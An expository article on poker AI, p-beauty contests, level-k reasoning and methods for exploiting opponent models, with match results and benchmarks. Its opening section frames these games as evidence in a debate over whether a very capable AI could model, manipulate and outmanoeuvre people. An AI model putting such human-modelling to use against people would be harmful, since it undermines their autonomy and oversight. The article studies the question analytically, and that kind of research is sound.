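# Poker AI, beauty-contest experiments and the advantage of modelling human reasoning

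## What it means to exploit an opponent's reasoning

In game theory, exploiting an opponent means departing from a safe strategy to earn more from the mistakes that opponent is likely to make. This requires an opponent model, which is an estimate of how a particular person, program or crowd will act in each situation. A safe strategy holds up against anyone and needs no such estimate. Computer scientists and economists have compared the two approaches mostly in games, where the rules are fixed and the score is a number.

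Results from poker AI and beauty-contest experiments seem to point in opposite directions. Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker, did not try to exploit their opponents' habits. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the earlier superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker did not look for weaknesses in their opponents either. A p-beauty contest, by contrast, rewards players for exploiting how others choose. Each player picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average, usually two-thirds, wins a prize. The game-theoretic answer is at the bottom of the range, but it loses. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed three contests for newspaper and magazine readers, in which the winning numbers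 were 13, 14.7 and 16.99.

The contrast matters to a dispute over whether a very capable AI could outmanoeuvre people. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate strategies to be worthwhile. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, add that people are harder to manipulate if some of their behaviour is inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) replies that Barak and Edelman's argument may shrink the AI's advantage, but not to near zero. Games are one of the few settings where researchers can measure how much a better model of people helps.

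### Equilibrium and its guarantee

A strategy is a rule for how to act in every situation a player could face in a game. It may involve chance, assigning a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

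In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. An equilibrium strategy in these games does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as neither seat has a built-in advantage or the players take turns in each seat.

Let v, the value of the game, be what the first player earns on average when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Since the second player's gains are the first player's losses, the first player's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v on average. In many games v is not zero, because the rules favour one seat. The second seat is worth −v, so a player who uses equilibrium strategies and spends half the rounds in each seat is guaranteed at least zero on average.

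Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that floor. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) defines it as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its worst-case opponent. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. No-limit hold'em has too many decision points to solve exactly, so poker programs use near-equilibrium strategies, which don't depend on who the opponent is but guarantee less than an exact equilibrium by the amount of their exploitability.

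### Three or more players

The argument fails with a third player at the table because it relies on one side's gains being the other side's losses. An opponent who departs from equilibrium may lose money to the third player and may also cost the equilibrium player money.

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a voting game. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses points. Otherwise the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who always chooses 0 against two who always choose 1 loses a point every round, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. Everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, but a player who does this against the same pair loses half a point a round on average. The player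 can stop losing only by finding out what the other two are doing and copying them.

This difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because all their equilibria have the same value and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. The players can therefore each compute an equilibrium separately without risk of a mismatch.

Ge and colleagues ask when a player in a symmetric game with more than two players can be sure of an equal share of the winnings. They prove that a worst-case guarantee requires the opponents to all use the same strategy and be limited in how they adapt, and requires the player to model them. Real games can be easier than the worst case. Pluribus beat professionals in six-player poker without any such guarantee, and Brown and Sandholm say their goal was to defeat strong humans in practice, because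 they had no theoretical solution concept to aim for.

The beauty contest also has many players, and playing its equilibrium does not protect a player when the others play differently. Guesses cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, and a higher guess makes no sense. A player who expects everyone else to see this will not go above 44.4, one who expects them to take that step as well will not go above 29.6, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0. This is the equilibrium because if everyone guesses 0, nobody gains by changing their guess. But if the others average 25, the target is about 17, and a guess of 0 will almost certainly lose to someone nearer the target.

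### Level-k reasoning

People tend to stop partway along that sequence, and level-k reasoning is the usual way to describe where they stop. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a level-k player best-responds to level k−1. In the two-thirds game, level-0 guesses scatter across the range and average 50, so level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players 22.2 and level-3 players 14.8. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

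*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), concludes that most people's first responses to an unfamiliar game reflect one to three steps of reasoning. Few or none are true level-0 players; level 0 is mostly the level-1 player's naive picture of everyone else. An exploiter facing such a crowd should guess two-thirds of its average, which means reasoning only about one step further than the crowd.

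It is less clear why people stop reasoning when they do. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) point out that the term "level-k" covers two possibilities: a player may be unable to think any further, or may believe that the opponents will not. Crawford and colleagues favour the second explanation but call the evidence inconclusive. The difference matters to an exploiter because a cognitive limit stays the same against a new opponent, whereas a player's beliefs can change as soon as they learn who or what they are facing.

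### A biased rock-paper-scissors player

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, and the value of the game is 0.

Against this opponent, always playing paper wins half the rounds, when the opponent plays rock, ties a quarter and loses a quarter to scissors, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. No other reply does as well. But the opponent could notice and switch to scissors.

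| Reply | Average against the biased opponent | Average after the switch to scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium player breaks even on average, both against the opponent's bias and after the switch. If q is the chance that the opponent has already switched to scissors, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25(1 − q) − q, which is positive only when q is below one in five.

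Level-k reasoning also predicts the switch. If the biased player is level 0, level 1 always plays paper, level 2 always plays scissors, level 3 always plays rock, and level 4 always plays paper again. A player who would otherwise win every round can tie every round by misjudging the opponent by one level, or lose every round by misjudging by two. The beauty contest has no such cycle, because each level's guess is lower than the one before, by ever smaller steps.

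### Three quantities

Let u(x, y) be the average payoff per round to a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses y. Let e be the equilibrium strategy, o the opponent's actual strategy, m the model of o, and b(m) the best response to m. As before, v is the value of the game.

What equilibrium play earns from the opponent's mistakes is

u(e, o) − v

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player's expected gain from an opponent's mistakes is never negative. In rock-paper-scissors it is always zero, which makes the game a poor guide to poker. It becomes positive if the game has a fourth move that loses to rock, paper and scissors, and the opponent chooses it by mistake in one round out of ten, playing as before in the rest. The equilibrium player, who never uses the new move, then earns an average of 0.10 a round without knowing anything about the opponent. Complex games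 are full of moves like this one, and as Brown and Sandholm note, near-equilibrium play can win there by waiting for people to choose them.

The added gain from modelling is what the best response earns beyond that:

u(b(o), o) − u(e, o)

Against the original biased opponent, the added gain is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. With the fourth move in the game, always-paper earns 0.325 and equilibrium play earns 0.10, so the added gain is 0.225. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds this gain to what equilibrium play earns above the value of the game. The sum is the total a best response earns above that value, and the paper uses it as the upper limit on what an equilibrium player can forgo. The formula assumes a perfect model of the opponent, b(o) rather than b(m), so in practice it gives a ceiling.

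The loss if the model is wrong is the exploitability of the response to the model:

v − (the lowest value of u(b(m), y) over every strategy y the opponent could use)

For always-paper this is 0 − (−1) = 1, four times the added gain. Most errors lead to smaller losses than this worst case. If the opponent plays all three moves equally often, always-paper breaks even, and if the opponent favours scissors as strongly as it was assumed to favour rock, always-paper loses 0.25 a round. Still, Johanson and colleagues call best responses brittle because they often do badly against opponents other than the one they were computed for. Much of the work on exploitative play is therefore a search for strategies that keep most of the added gain while capping this loss.

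A model of an opponent can be wrong even when the opponent isn't trying to mislead it. Li and Huang single out opponents who stray slightly from equilibrium at many decision points instead of making a large mistake at one. They expect this pattern from human players, and it is hard to model because the evidence at any single point builds up slowly. Other opponents are more complicated than the model allows for. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, give the example of fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to their frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can do the same count, predict its next move and beat it.

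McCracken and Bowling also show that the gain can be worth the risk. They ran round-robin tournaments of rock-paper-scissors between 24 programs that modelled their opponents and one that chose at random. The random player, which no opponent could exploit, came 20th out of 25. Five of the modellers had negative scores and would have done better with the equilibrium strategy of playing at random, but most of the field did better by modelling. The ranking depends on which programs enter, because modelling works better against predictable opponents.

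In the beauty contest, a player risks very little by relying on a model of the crowd, because a lone player who guesses 0 among many shallow reasoners can expect to win nothing anyway. In two-player poker, relying on a model of the opponent puts at risk a guaranteed minimum that the player already had. This partly explains the contrast between the two games, but it doesn't explain the success of Pluribus, which won at a six-player table without a guaranteed minimum.

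Matches between poker programs and professionals measure what near-equilibrium play earns from human mistakes. They can't measure the added gain from modelling, because nobody knows the professionals' strategies well enough to compute a best response. When two programs play each other, researchers can fix one program's strategy, compute the best response to it, and then test that response against a different opponent. This measures the gain from near-equilibrium play, the added gain from modelling, and the result when the opponent changes, but only for the mistakes of machines. Chess at odds, Diplomacy and Go test whether knowing how people play helps a program that is already strong, and what happens when such a program meets play unlike anything in its training. Laboratory games in which a program exploits people come closest to measuring the added gain against humans, but most of these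 games are much smaller than poker. Beauty contests measure how deeply a crowd reasons, and repeating them with new opponents or experienced players shows how long an estimate of that depth stays accurate. Forecasting studies measure how well a model predicts human choices, which limits what any exploiter could earn, but they don't measure the earnings themselves.

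## Poker programs against professionals

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and all players share five public ones. Players bet once before any public card appears, and again after the third, fourth and fifth. At each turn a player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If two or more players stay in to the end, the best five-card hand takes the pot. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. In a two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses about 750 mbb/game, because they pay a whole big blind in one hand and half of one in the next.

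Programs mastered heads-up (two-player) poker first. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet, which leaves about 10^13 decision points in the heads-up game. The program Polaris beat professionals at heads-up limit in 2008, and its successor Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015. The solution took over 900 processor-years to compute and 11 terabytes to store (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. Its heads-up version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once.

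### How Libratus worked

Libratus was the first program to beat top specialists at heads-up no-limit hold'em. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes its three parts: a blueprint strategy for the whole game, a solver that refined the blueprint during play, and a self-improver that repaired it overnight.

The blueprint is a solution to a smaller game that resembles hold'em. The smaller game allows only some bet sizes, since a $101 bet differs little from a $100 bet. It also treats similar hands as identical in the last two betting rounds. For the final round, an algorithm sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

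Libratus solved this smaller game with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. The program starts by choosing actions at random. It deals a hand, plays both sides and reviews the decisions of one side. Because it has both strategies, it can calculate what each available action would have earned. An action's regret is a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mix of actions.

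Suppose the program folds, calls and raises with equal probability, and that folding would have earned 0 chips, calling 3 and raising −6. The mix earns −1 on average, so the regret of folding goes up by 1, that of calling goes up by 4, and that of raising goes down by 5. The program next chooses among the actions with positive total regret, in proportion to those totals. If these are the first entries in the totals, it folds a fifth of the time, calls four-fifths of the time and never raises. The sides then swap roles, and the process repeats hand after hand.

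Over many hands, the average regret shrinks towards zero. Once it is close to zero for both sides, neither side could have earned much more with any other fixed strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's average strategy over the run is then close to an equilibrium. CFR needs no records of human play.

Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third betting round on, it built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, called a subgame, and solved it in real time without grouping any cards. A subgame is hard to solve on its own because the right play depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how the opponent has played so far. Earlier programs solved subgames as if the opponent had followed the blueprint, and an opponent who played differently could exploit this.

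Safe subgame solving avoids the problem by giving the opponent an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. For each hand they might hold, they can either play on against the new strategy or take a payoff equal to the hand's estimated value under the blueprint. The solver looks for a strategy that makes playing on as unattractive as possible compared with the payoff. If the estimates are accurate and no hand does better by playing on, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the solved subgames could achieve.

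Brown and Sandholm tested the method on three reduced versions of poker, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Safe solving cut exploitability from 91.3 to 22.6 mbb/game in one version, from 41.3 to 9.84 in another and from 346 to 72.6 in the third. Solving without the safeguard cut it further in the first version, to 5.51, but raised it to 397 in the second.

The solver also handled unfamiliar bet sizes. Earlier programs rounded such bets to the nearest size in their model. Libratus instead solved a new subgame that included the actual bet, and repeated this for each further unfamiliar bet by the opponent. In a small test game, this nested solving reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/game. It also improved results against Baby Tartanian8, the leading program of 2016. The raw blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/game, which is within the margin of error, while the version with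 full nested solving won by 63 ± 28.

In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets, and the self-improver reduced the errors this caused. After each day of the match against professionals, it chose three of the first-round bet sizes that they had used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint, and computed equilibrium responses to them overnight. The professionals' bets revealed gaps in the program's own strategy, and the repairs would work against any opponent. One variant of the procedure, however, assumed that opponents would keep using a particular size, which Brown and Sandholm concede one could view as exploitative. Libratus used the responses from this variant only when an opponent chose that size most of the time.

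### What Pluribus changed

With six players, CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and an equilibrium would not guarantee a player's winnings. In their later paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm kept the method and tested whether it worked in practice. Self-play produced the blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

The main change was to the search during play. Libratus solved each subgame to the end of the hand, which takes too much computing with six players. Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead, as chess programs do, but a simple version of this fails when players have hidden information. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will then play each move with equal probability. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth 0, so the program may settle on always playing rock. An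 opponent who notices can win by playing paper every time.

Pluribus therefore let each player in its search choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan does badly in this search because one of the four continuations exploits it. Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it could hold in the situation before playing its actual hand. If it bet only with its best cards, for instance, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet.

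Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. It ran a new search in each situation, but did not adjust its strategy when a particular player folded too often or bluffed too much. It also had no equivalent of Libratus's overnight repairs.

### The matches

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to how well each did compared with the others. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game overall and beat each player individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of winning by that much through luck is about 0.0002. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals typically win about 50 mbb/game.

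DeepStack, which another group developed at about the same time, also solved subgames during play, using a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. It beat professionals in an online experiment, but Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in heads-up no-limit. They add that nobody had shown DeepStack to be better than earlier leading programs in direct matches.

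Pluribus played two kinds of match in 2019. In one, it played against five professionals drawn from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The players used fixed aliases, so the professionals could track Pluribus's habits over the 12 days. Professionals who did well earned more per hand. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not coordinate against the human.

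| Match | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, heads-up | 4 | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus with five professionals | 13, in rotation | 10,000 | 48 (standard error 25) |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional | 2, separately | 10,000 | 32 (standard error 15) |

Both Pluribus results passed a one-sided test of whether the program was profitable, but neither win rate is precise. The estimate of 48 mbb/game has a two-standard-error range of −2 to 98. Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22), while Ferguson's loss of 25 (standard error 20) was not statistically significant on its own. The win rate against five professionals stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the players had not found a weakness to exploit. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019) notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate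 than Libratus and DeepStack, but the rates are hard to compare because the opponents differed and Pluribus played at a six-player table.

Poker results contain so much luck that even long matches can be inconclusive. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports a program that played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the champion program of 2018, and finished 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/game ahead. The Pluribus matches could be much shorter because Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a statistical method that removes part of the luck. AIVAT estimates how much the deal of the cards and the program's own random choices helped or hurt the program, and subtracts that from the result. The corrections average zero, so they do not favour either side. Provost and colleagues find that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. AIVAT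 requires knowledge of a player's strategy, so Brown and Sandholm could not use it to rank the professionals at the six-player table.

### Why the programs did not exploit the professionals

Brown and Sandholm's main reason for not exploiting opponents was that doing so makes a program exploitable in turn. If the program bluffs more because an opponent folds too often, the opponent can respond by calling more. They made an exception for one conservative family of methods, which belongs with the programs built to exploit a particular opponent.

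In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm add that outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability. In the match against Elias, for example, the standard error on his overall loss rate was still 22 mbb/game after 5,000 hands, even with AIVAT removing much of the luck. That rate is a single number, whereas a useful opponent model has to estimate what a player does in thousands of different situations, most of which come up rarely.

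Both reasons concern the risks and the methods of the time, so they don't show that the professionals had few weaknesses to exploit or that a better method would have failed.

The programs won anyway because near-equilibrium play automatically profits from some of an opponent's mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take in that situation and that loses money against perfect play. A frequency mistake is playing an equilibrium action too often or too rarely. Of the two, equilibrium play earns money only from expected-value mistakes.

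Suppose all the public cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, and the program bets another 100. It makes this bet either with a hand that is certain to win or with a worthless hand, as a bluff. At equilibrium it bluffs once for every two bets with the winning hand. An opponent with a middling hand can beat only the bluffs. By calling, they win 200 chips a third of the time and lose 100 two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0, the same as folding.

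An opponent who always folds middling hands here, or always calls with them, therefore loses nothing to the equilibrium program. An exploiting program could earn more from both players by bluffing with every worthless hand against the one who always folds and never bluffing against the one who always calls. But an opponent who calls with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff loses 100 chips every time, and the equilibrium program wins them without modelling the opponent.

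Professionals may make expected-value mistakes partly because they are used to exploiting other people. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) argues that even good human players rely on strategies that work mostly against weaker humans and do worse against equilibrium programs. For example, folding a good hand to a big bet makes sense against someone who rarely bluffs but may be a mistake against a program that bluffs at the equilibrium rate.

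Libratus played close to equilibrium and won an estimated 147 mbb/game from the mistakes of four specialists. Any additional gain from modelling them would have come from exploiting actions they took too often or too rarely, and from steering them into situations where they often made large errors. No program that exploited its opponents in this way played these professionals, so the matches do not show whether the additional gain would have been close to zero or several times 147 mbb/game.

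### How close to equilibrium the programs were

The strategies of this period were "near" equilibrium in the sense that their designers aimed for an equilibrium and came close to it in a simplified game. Lisý and Bowling tested how close the strategies were to equilibrium in the full game, using a method they call local best response.

Local best response plays against a program while looking up the program's probability of taking each action. After each action, it updates the chance that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody raised again for the rest of the hand. A true best response would plan further ahead, so the program's exploitability is at least the amount local best response wins.

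Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition: the University of Alberta's Hyperborean from 2013 and 2014, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The top three programs in 2016 finished within 24 mbb/game of each other. Yet all four tested programs were exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/game, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Even when local best response could only call or fold, it won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/game.

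Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. Local best response still won over 4,700 mbb/game from each Hyperborean when it used only bet sizes included in that program's strategy. Including too few bet sizes also made programs weaker. A fifth program kept every hand distinct, but its strategy included only pot-sized and all-in bets. Opponents who kept to those bets could win at most 90 mbb/game from it, but local best response won 2,403 when it could use other sizes.

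Lisý and Bowling did not test Libratus, DeepStack, Pluribus or the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, though they expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable. Libratus was designed to avoid both weaknesses, because it grouped no hands during actual play and computed responses to unfamiliar bets in the later rounds. However, its methods have been measured exactly only in much smaller games. Libratus also solved without the safeguard once in each hand, when play first reached the third betting round, because this often worked well in practice.

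A program's exploitability is a poor guide to how well it does in ordinary matches. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four competition programs, but it lost to Slumbot. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from Libratus's blueprint, its result against Baby Tartanian8 improved from −8 to 18 mbb/game, but the strategy became more predictable and so more exploitable.

Slumbot's results show how much modelling an opponent can add to a program's winnings. Slumbot lost to Baby Tartanian8 by about 12 mbb/game in 2016, while local best response beat it by about 4,000 mbb/game. Local best response had direct access to Slumbot's strategy, and with this perfect model it won more than 300 times as much as a strong program did without one. However, Slumbot could not adapt, and nobody can look up a professional's probabilities in this way. People also may not share the weaknesses that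 grouping hands causes in a program.

### Poker AI in late 2026

Poker programs are now mostly tested against each other rather than against professionals. A common benchmark is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program for studying poker. "GTO" stands for "game-theoretic optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and computes its strategy in real time. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero.

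GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents in the benchmark, but the company also sells tools for exploiting opponents. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature for Omaha, a related form of poker, that lets users enter an opponent's typical mistakes and compute how to profit from them.

Provost and colleagues had general-purpose language models play GTO Wizard AI for 5,000 hands each, without extra training or tools. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362 mbb/game, about twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, the best model in the test, lost 160. Some of its losses came from misreading its cards. In about 2% of hands, it mistook cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse.

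*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that gives language models expert help during play. Software classifies the situation, retrieves relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions, from which the model picks one.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −57 ± 21 |
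| Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill | −87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | −132 ± 19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −132 ± 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | −170 ± 28 |
| Slumbot | −194 ± 41 |

GPT-5.5 and the expert rules lost equally heavily on their own, and together they lost less than half as much. With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5 also lost far less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, although GPT-5.5 and Slumbot have not played each other.

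These scores probably understate how much an opponent who exploits the models' habits could win. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt, so the benchmark penalizes only expected-value mistakes. Provost and colleagues found that language models vary their play too little, so their actions reveal their cards. For instance, when GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards, it nearly always had one of the best starting hands, so an opponent who knew this could fold.

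Language models also play each other in Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform rates them on ten games, including heads-up no-limit hold'em. The ratings come from matches between language models, so they do not show how any model would do against GTO Wizard AI or a professional.

The poker tournament in *Game Arena* also gave models a chance to exploit each other. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier computer competitions mostly avoided opponent modelling by treating each hand separately. In their tournament of 900,000 hands, models played sessions of 100 hands and could see the full record of the session so far, including the opponent's private cards from every finished hand. Their instructions were to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart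 from it only to exploit an opponent. The final win rates combine skill at equilibrium play with skill at exploitation, so a model could come out ahead by making fewer expected-value mistakes without exploiting anyone.

The same problem affects *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested older language models on smaller poker games. The models lost to equilibrium programs, but some beat programs that had learned in other ways, and the paper concludes that large models can exploit such opponents. But each pairing played only 100 games, and sounder play could explain the wins just as well as exploitation.

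A more direct test is to compare the same model with and without a memory of its opponents. *Poker Arena* (2026) did this in a study of seven language models, whose main tournaments covered 1,000 hands. Memory that carried over between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

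## Poker programs built to exploit a particular opponent

Researchers can play a poker program against another program whose strategy stays fixed, and measure how much more it wins by modelling that opponent and how much it loses when the model is wrong.

### Tailored responses in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues measured both in heads-up limit hold'em, with seven programs as opponents. Five were designed for equilibrium play: PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, which together had won the 2006 computer poker competition, and the newer S1239, S1399 and S2298. The other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts at exploitative play and had severe weaknesses.

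The method, called frequentist best response, starts with a record of the opponent playing about 5 million hands, with all the cards visible. The other player in these hands never folds and chooses at random between calling and raising, which leads the opponent into a wide range of situations. A computer simplifies the game by treating similar hands as identical, then counts what the opponent did in each situation. These counts form a model of the opponent. If the opponent raised in 30 out of 100 cases of one kind, the model raises 30% of the time in such cases. Where there is no record, the model calls. The computer then calculates a best response to the model. A million hands were enough to produce a reasonable response.

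Each tailored response then played all seven opponents, as did CFR5, a near-equilibrium program for the same smaller game. The table gives their winnings in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the game's two bet sizes. On this scale, too, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Opponent | Response tailored to this opponent | Responses tailored to the other six | CFR5 (near-equilibrium) |
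|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −442 to −20 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −499 to 105 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −557 to −48 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −701 to −26 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −359 to 75 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −305 to 91 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −377 to −32 | 17 |

CFR5 beat every opponent, but the response tailored to each opponent always won more. On average, the tailored responses won 563 millibets a hand from their intended opponents, while CFR5 won 64. Most of the gap comes from A60 and A80. Without them, the averages are 145 and 63, so near-equilibrium play won a little under half as much as a tailored response. An exact best response in the full game would win at least as much as the tailored one, so CFR5's share of the maximum possible winnings may be smaller.

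The tailored responses did badly against programs other than their targets. Over the seven opponents and CFR5 together, they averaged between −148 and +3 millibets a hand, while CFR5 averaged +56. A60 was weak, losing 93 to CFR5, but it beat all six responses aimed at other programs. Even small differences between opponents reduced a response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long the method had run, but the response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the response built for S1239 won 106.

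The response to PsOpti4 earns 101 millibets a hand more than CFR5 does when the opponent is PsOpti4, but an average of 228 less when the opponent is one of the other six programs, picked at random. Its expected winnings are therefore higher than CFR5's only when the chance of facing PsOpti4 is above about 70%.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which a hidden draw before each hand forces the opponent to follow the model with probability w and otherwise leaves them free to play anything. If w is 0, the strategy is an ordinary equilibrium, and if w is 1, it is a best response to the model. In between, it has to earn money from the model while limiting its losses to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply.

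With u, v and m as before, a restricted Nash response is the strategy x that maximises

w · u(x, m) + (1 − w) · (v − exploitability of x)

The restricted response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is equally or less exploitable, because a strategy that earned more would score higher in this formula. The formula also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy scores at least v, so the restricted response does too, and its exploitability is therefore at most w/(1 − w) times the amount by which its earnings against the model exceed v. At w = 1/2, for example, the possible loss is no larger than the expected gain.

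The biased rock-paper-scissors player from earlier shows why this works better than mixing two strategies. That player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. For any w between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted response is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. Against this opponent, paper gains an average of 1/4 a round and rock breaks even, so the response gains an average of 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the response loses two-thirds of the rounds and wins one-third, for an average of −1/3. The average is also −1/3 if the opponent switches to always playing paper.

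| Strategy | Average against the biased opponent | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1/4 | −1 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| Always paper in a third of rounds, equal probabilities in the rest | +1/12 | −1/3 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0 |

The simple mixture gains half as much for the same risk because it still plays scissors, the worst reply to this opponent, in two rounds out of nine. The restricted response plays rock instead, which breaks even against the opponent's bias and beats the scissors that an opponent would use to punish paper.

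In poker, too, most of the gain comes from the first small amount of risk. Johanson and colleagues plotted winnings against exploitability for a range of w and found that a response could be made far less exploitable with little loss of profit. Li and Huang report that in a much smaller poker game, against an opponent who called too often, the restricted response at w = 1/2 kept 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

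Johanson and colleagues then computed restricted responses to the same seven programs, choosing w so that each response was exploitable for about 100 millibets a hand. These responses won an average of 207 millibets a hand from their intended opponents, or 115 excluding A60 and A80. With those two excluded, they kept over 60% of what the tailored responses had gained over CFR5. Each response averaged between 43 and 78 over all eight opponents, and four of the seven beat CFR5's average of 56. The response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the response to S1239 did.

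Another test used a program that was not given its opponent's identity. It had four ready-made responses, one each for PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and learned during a 1,000-hand match which earned the most. With the original tailored responses, the program did better than CFR5 on average against those four opponents, but only because it won so much from A80. With restricted responses, it also did better than CFR5 against two outside programs from the 2006 competition, BluffBot and Monash. Some of the weaknesses it exploited were evidently common to many programs.

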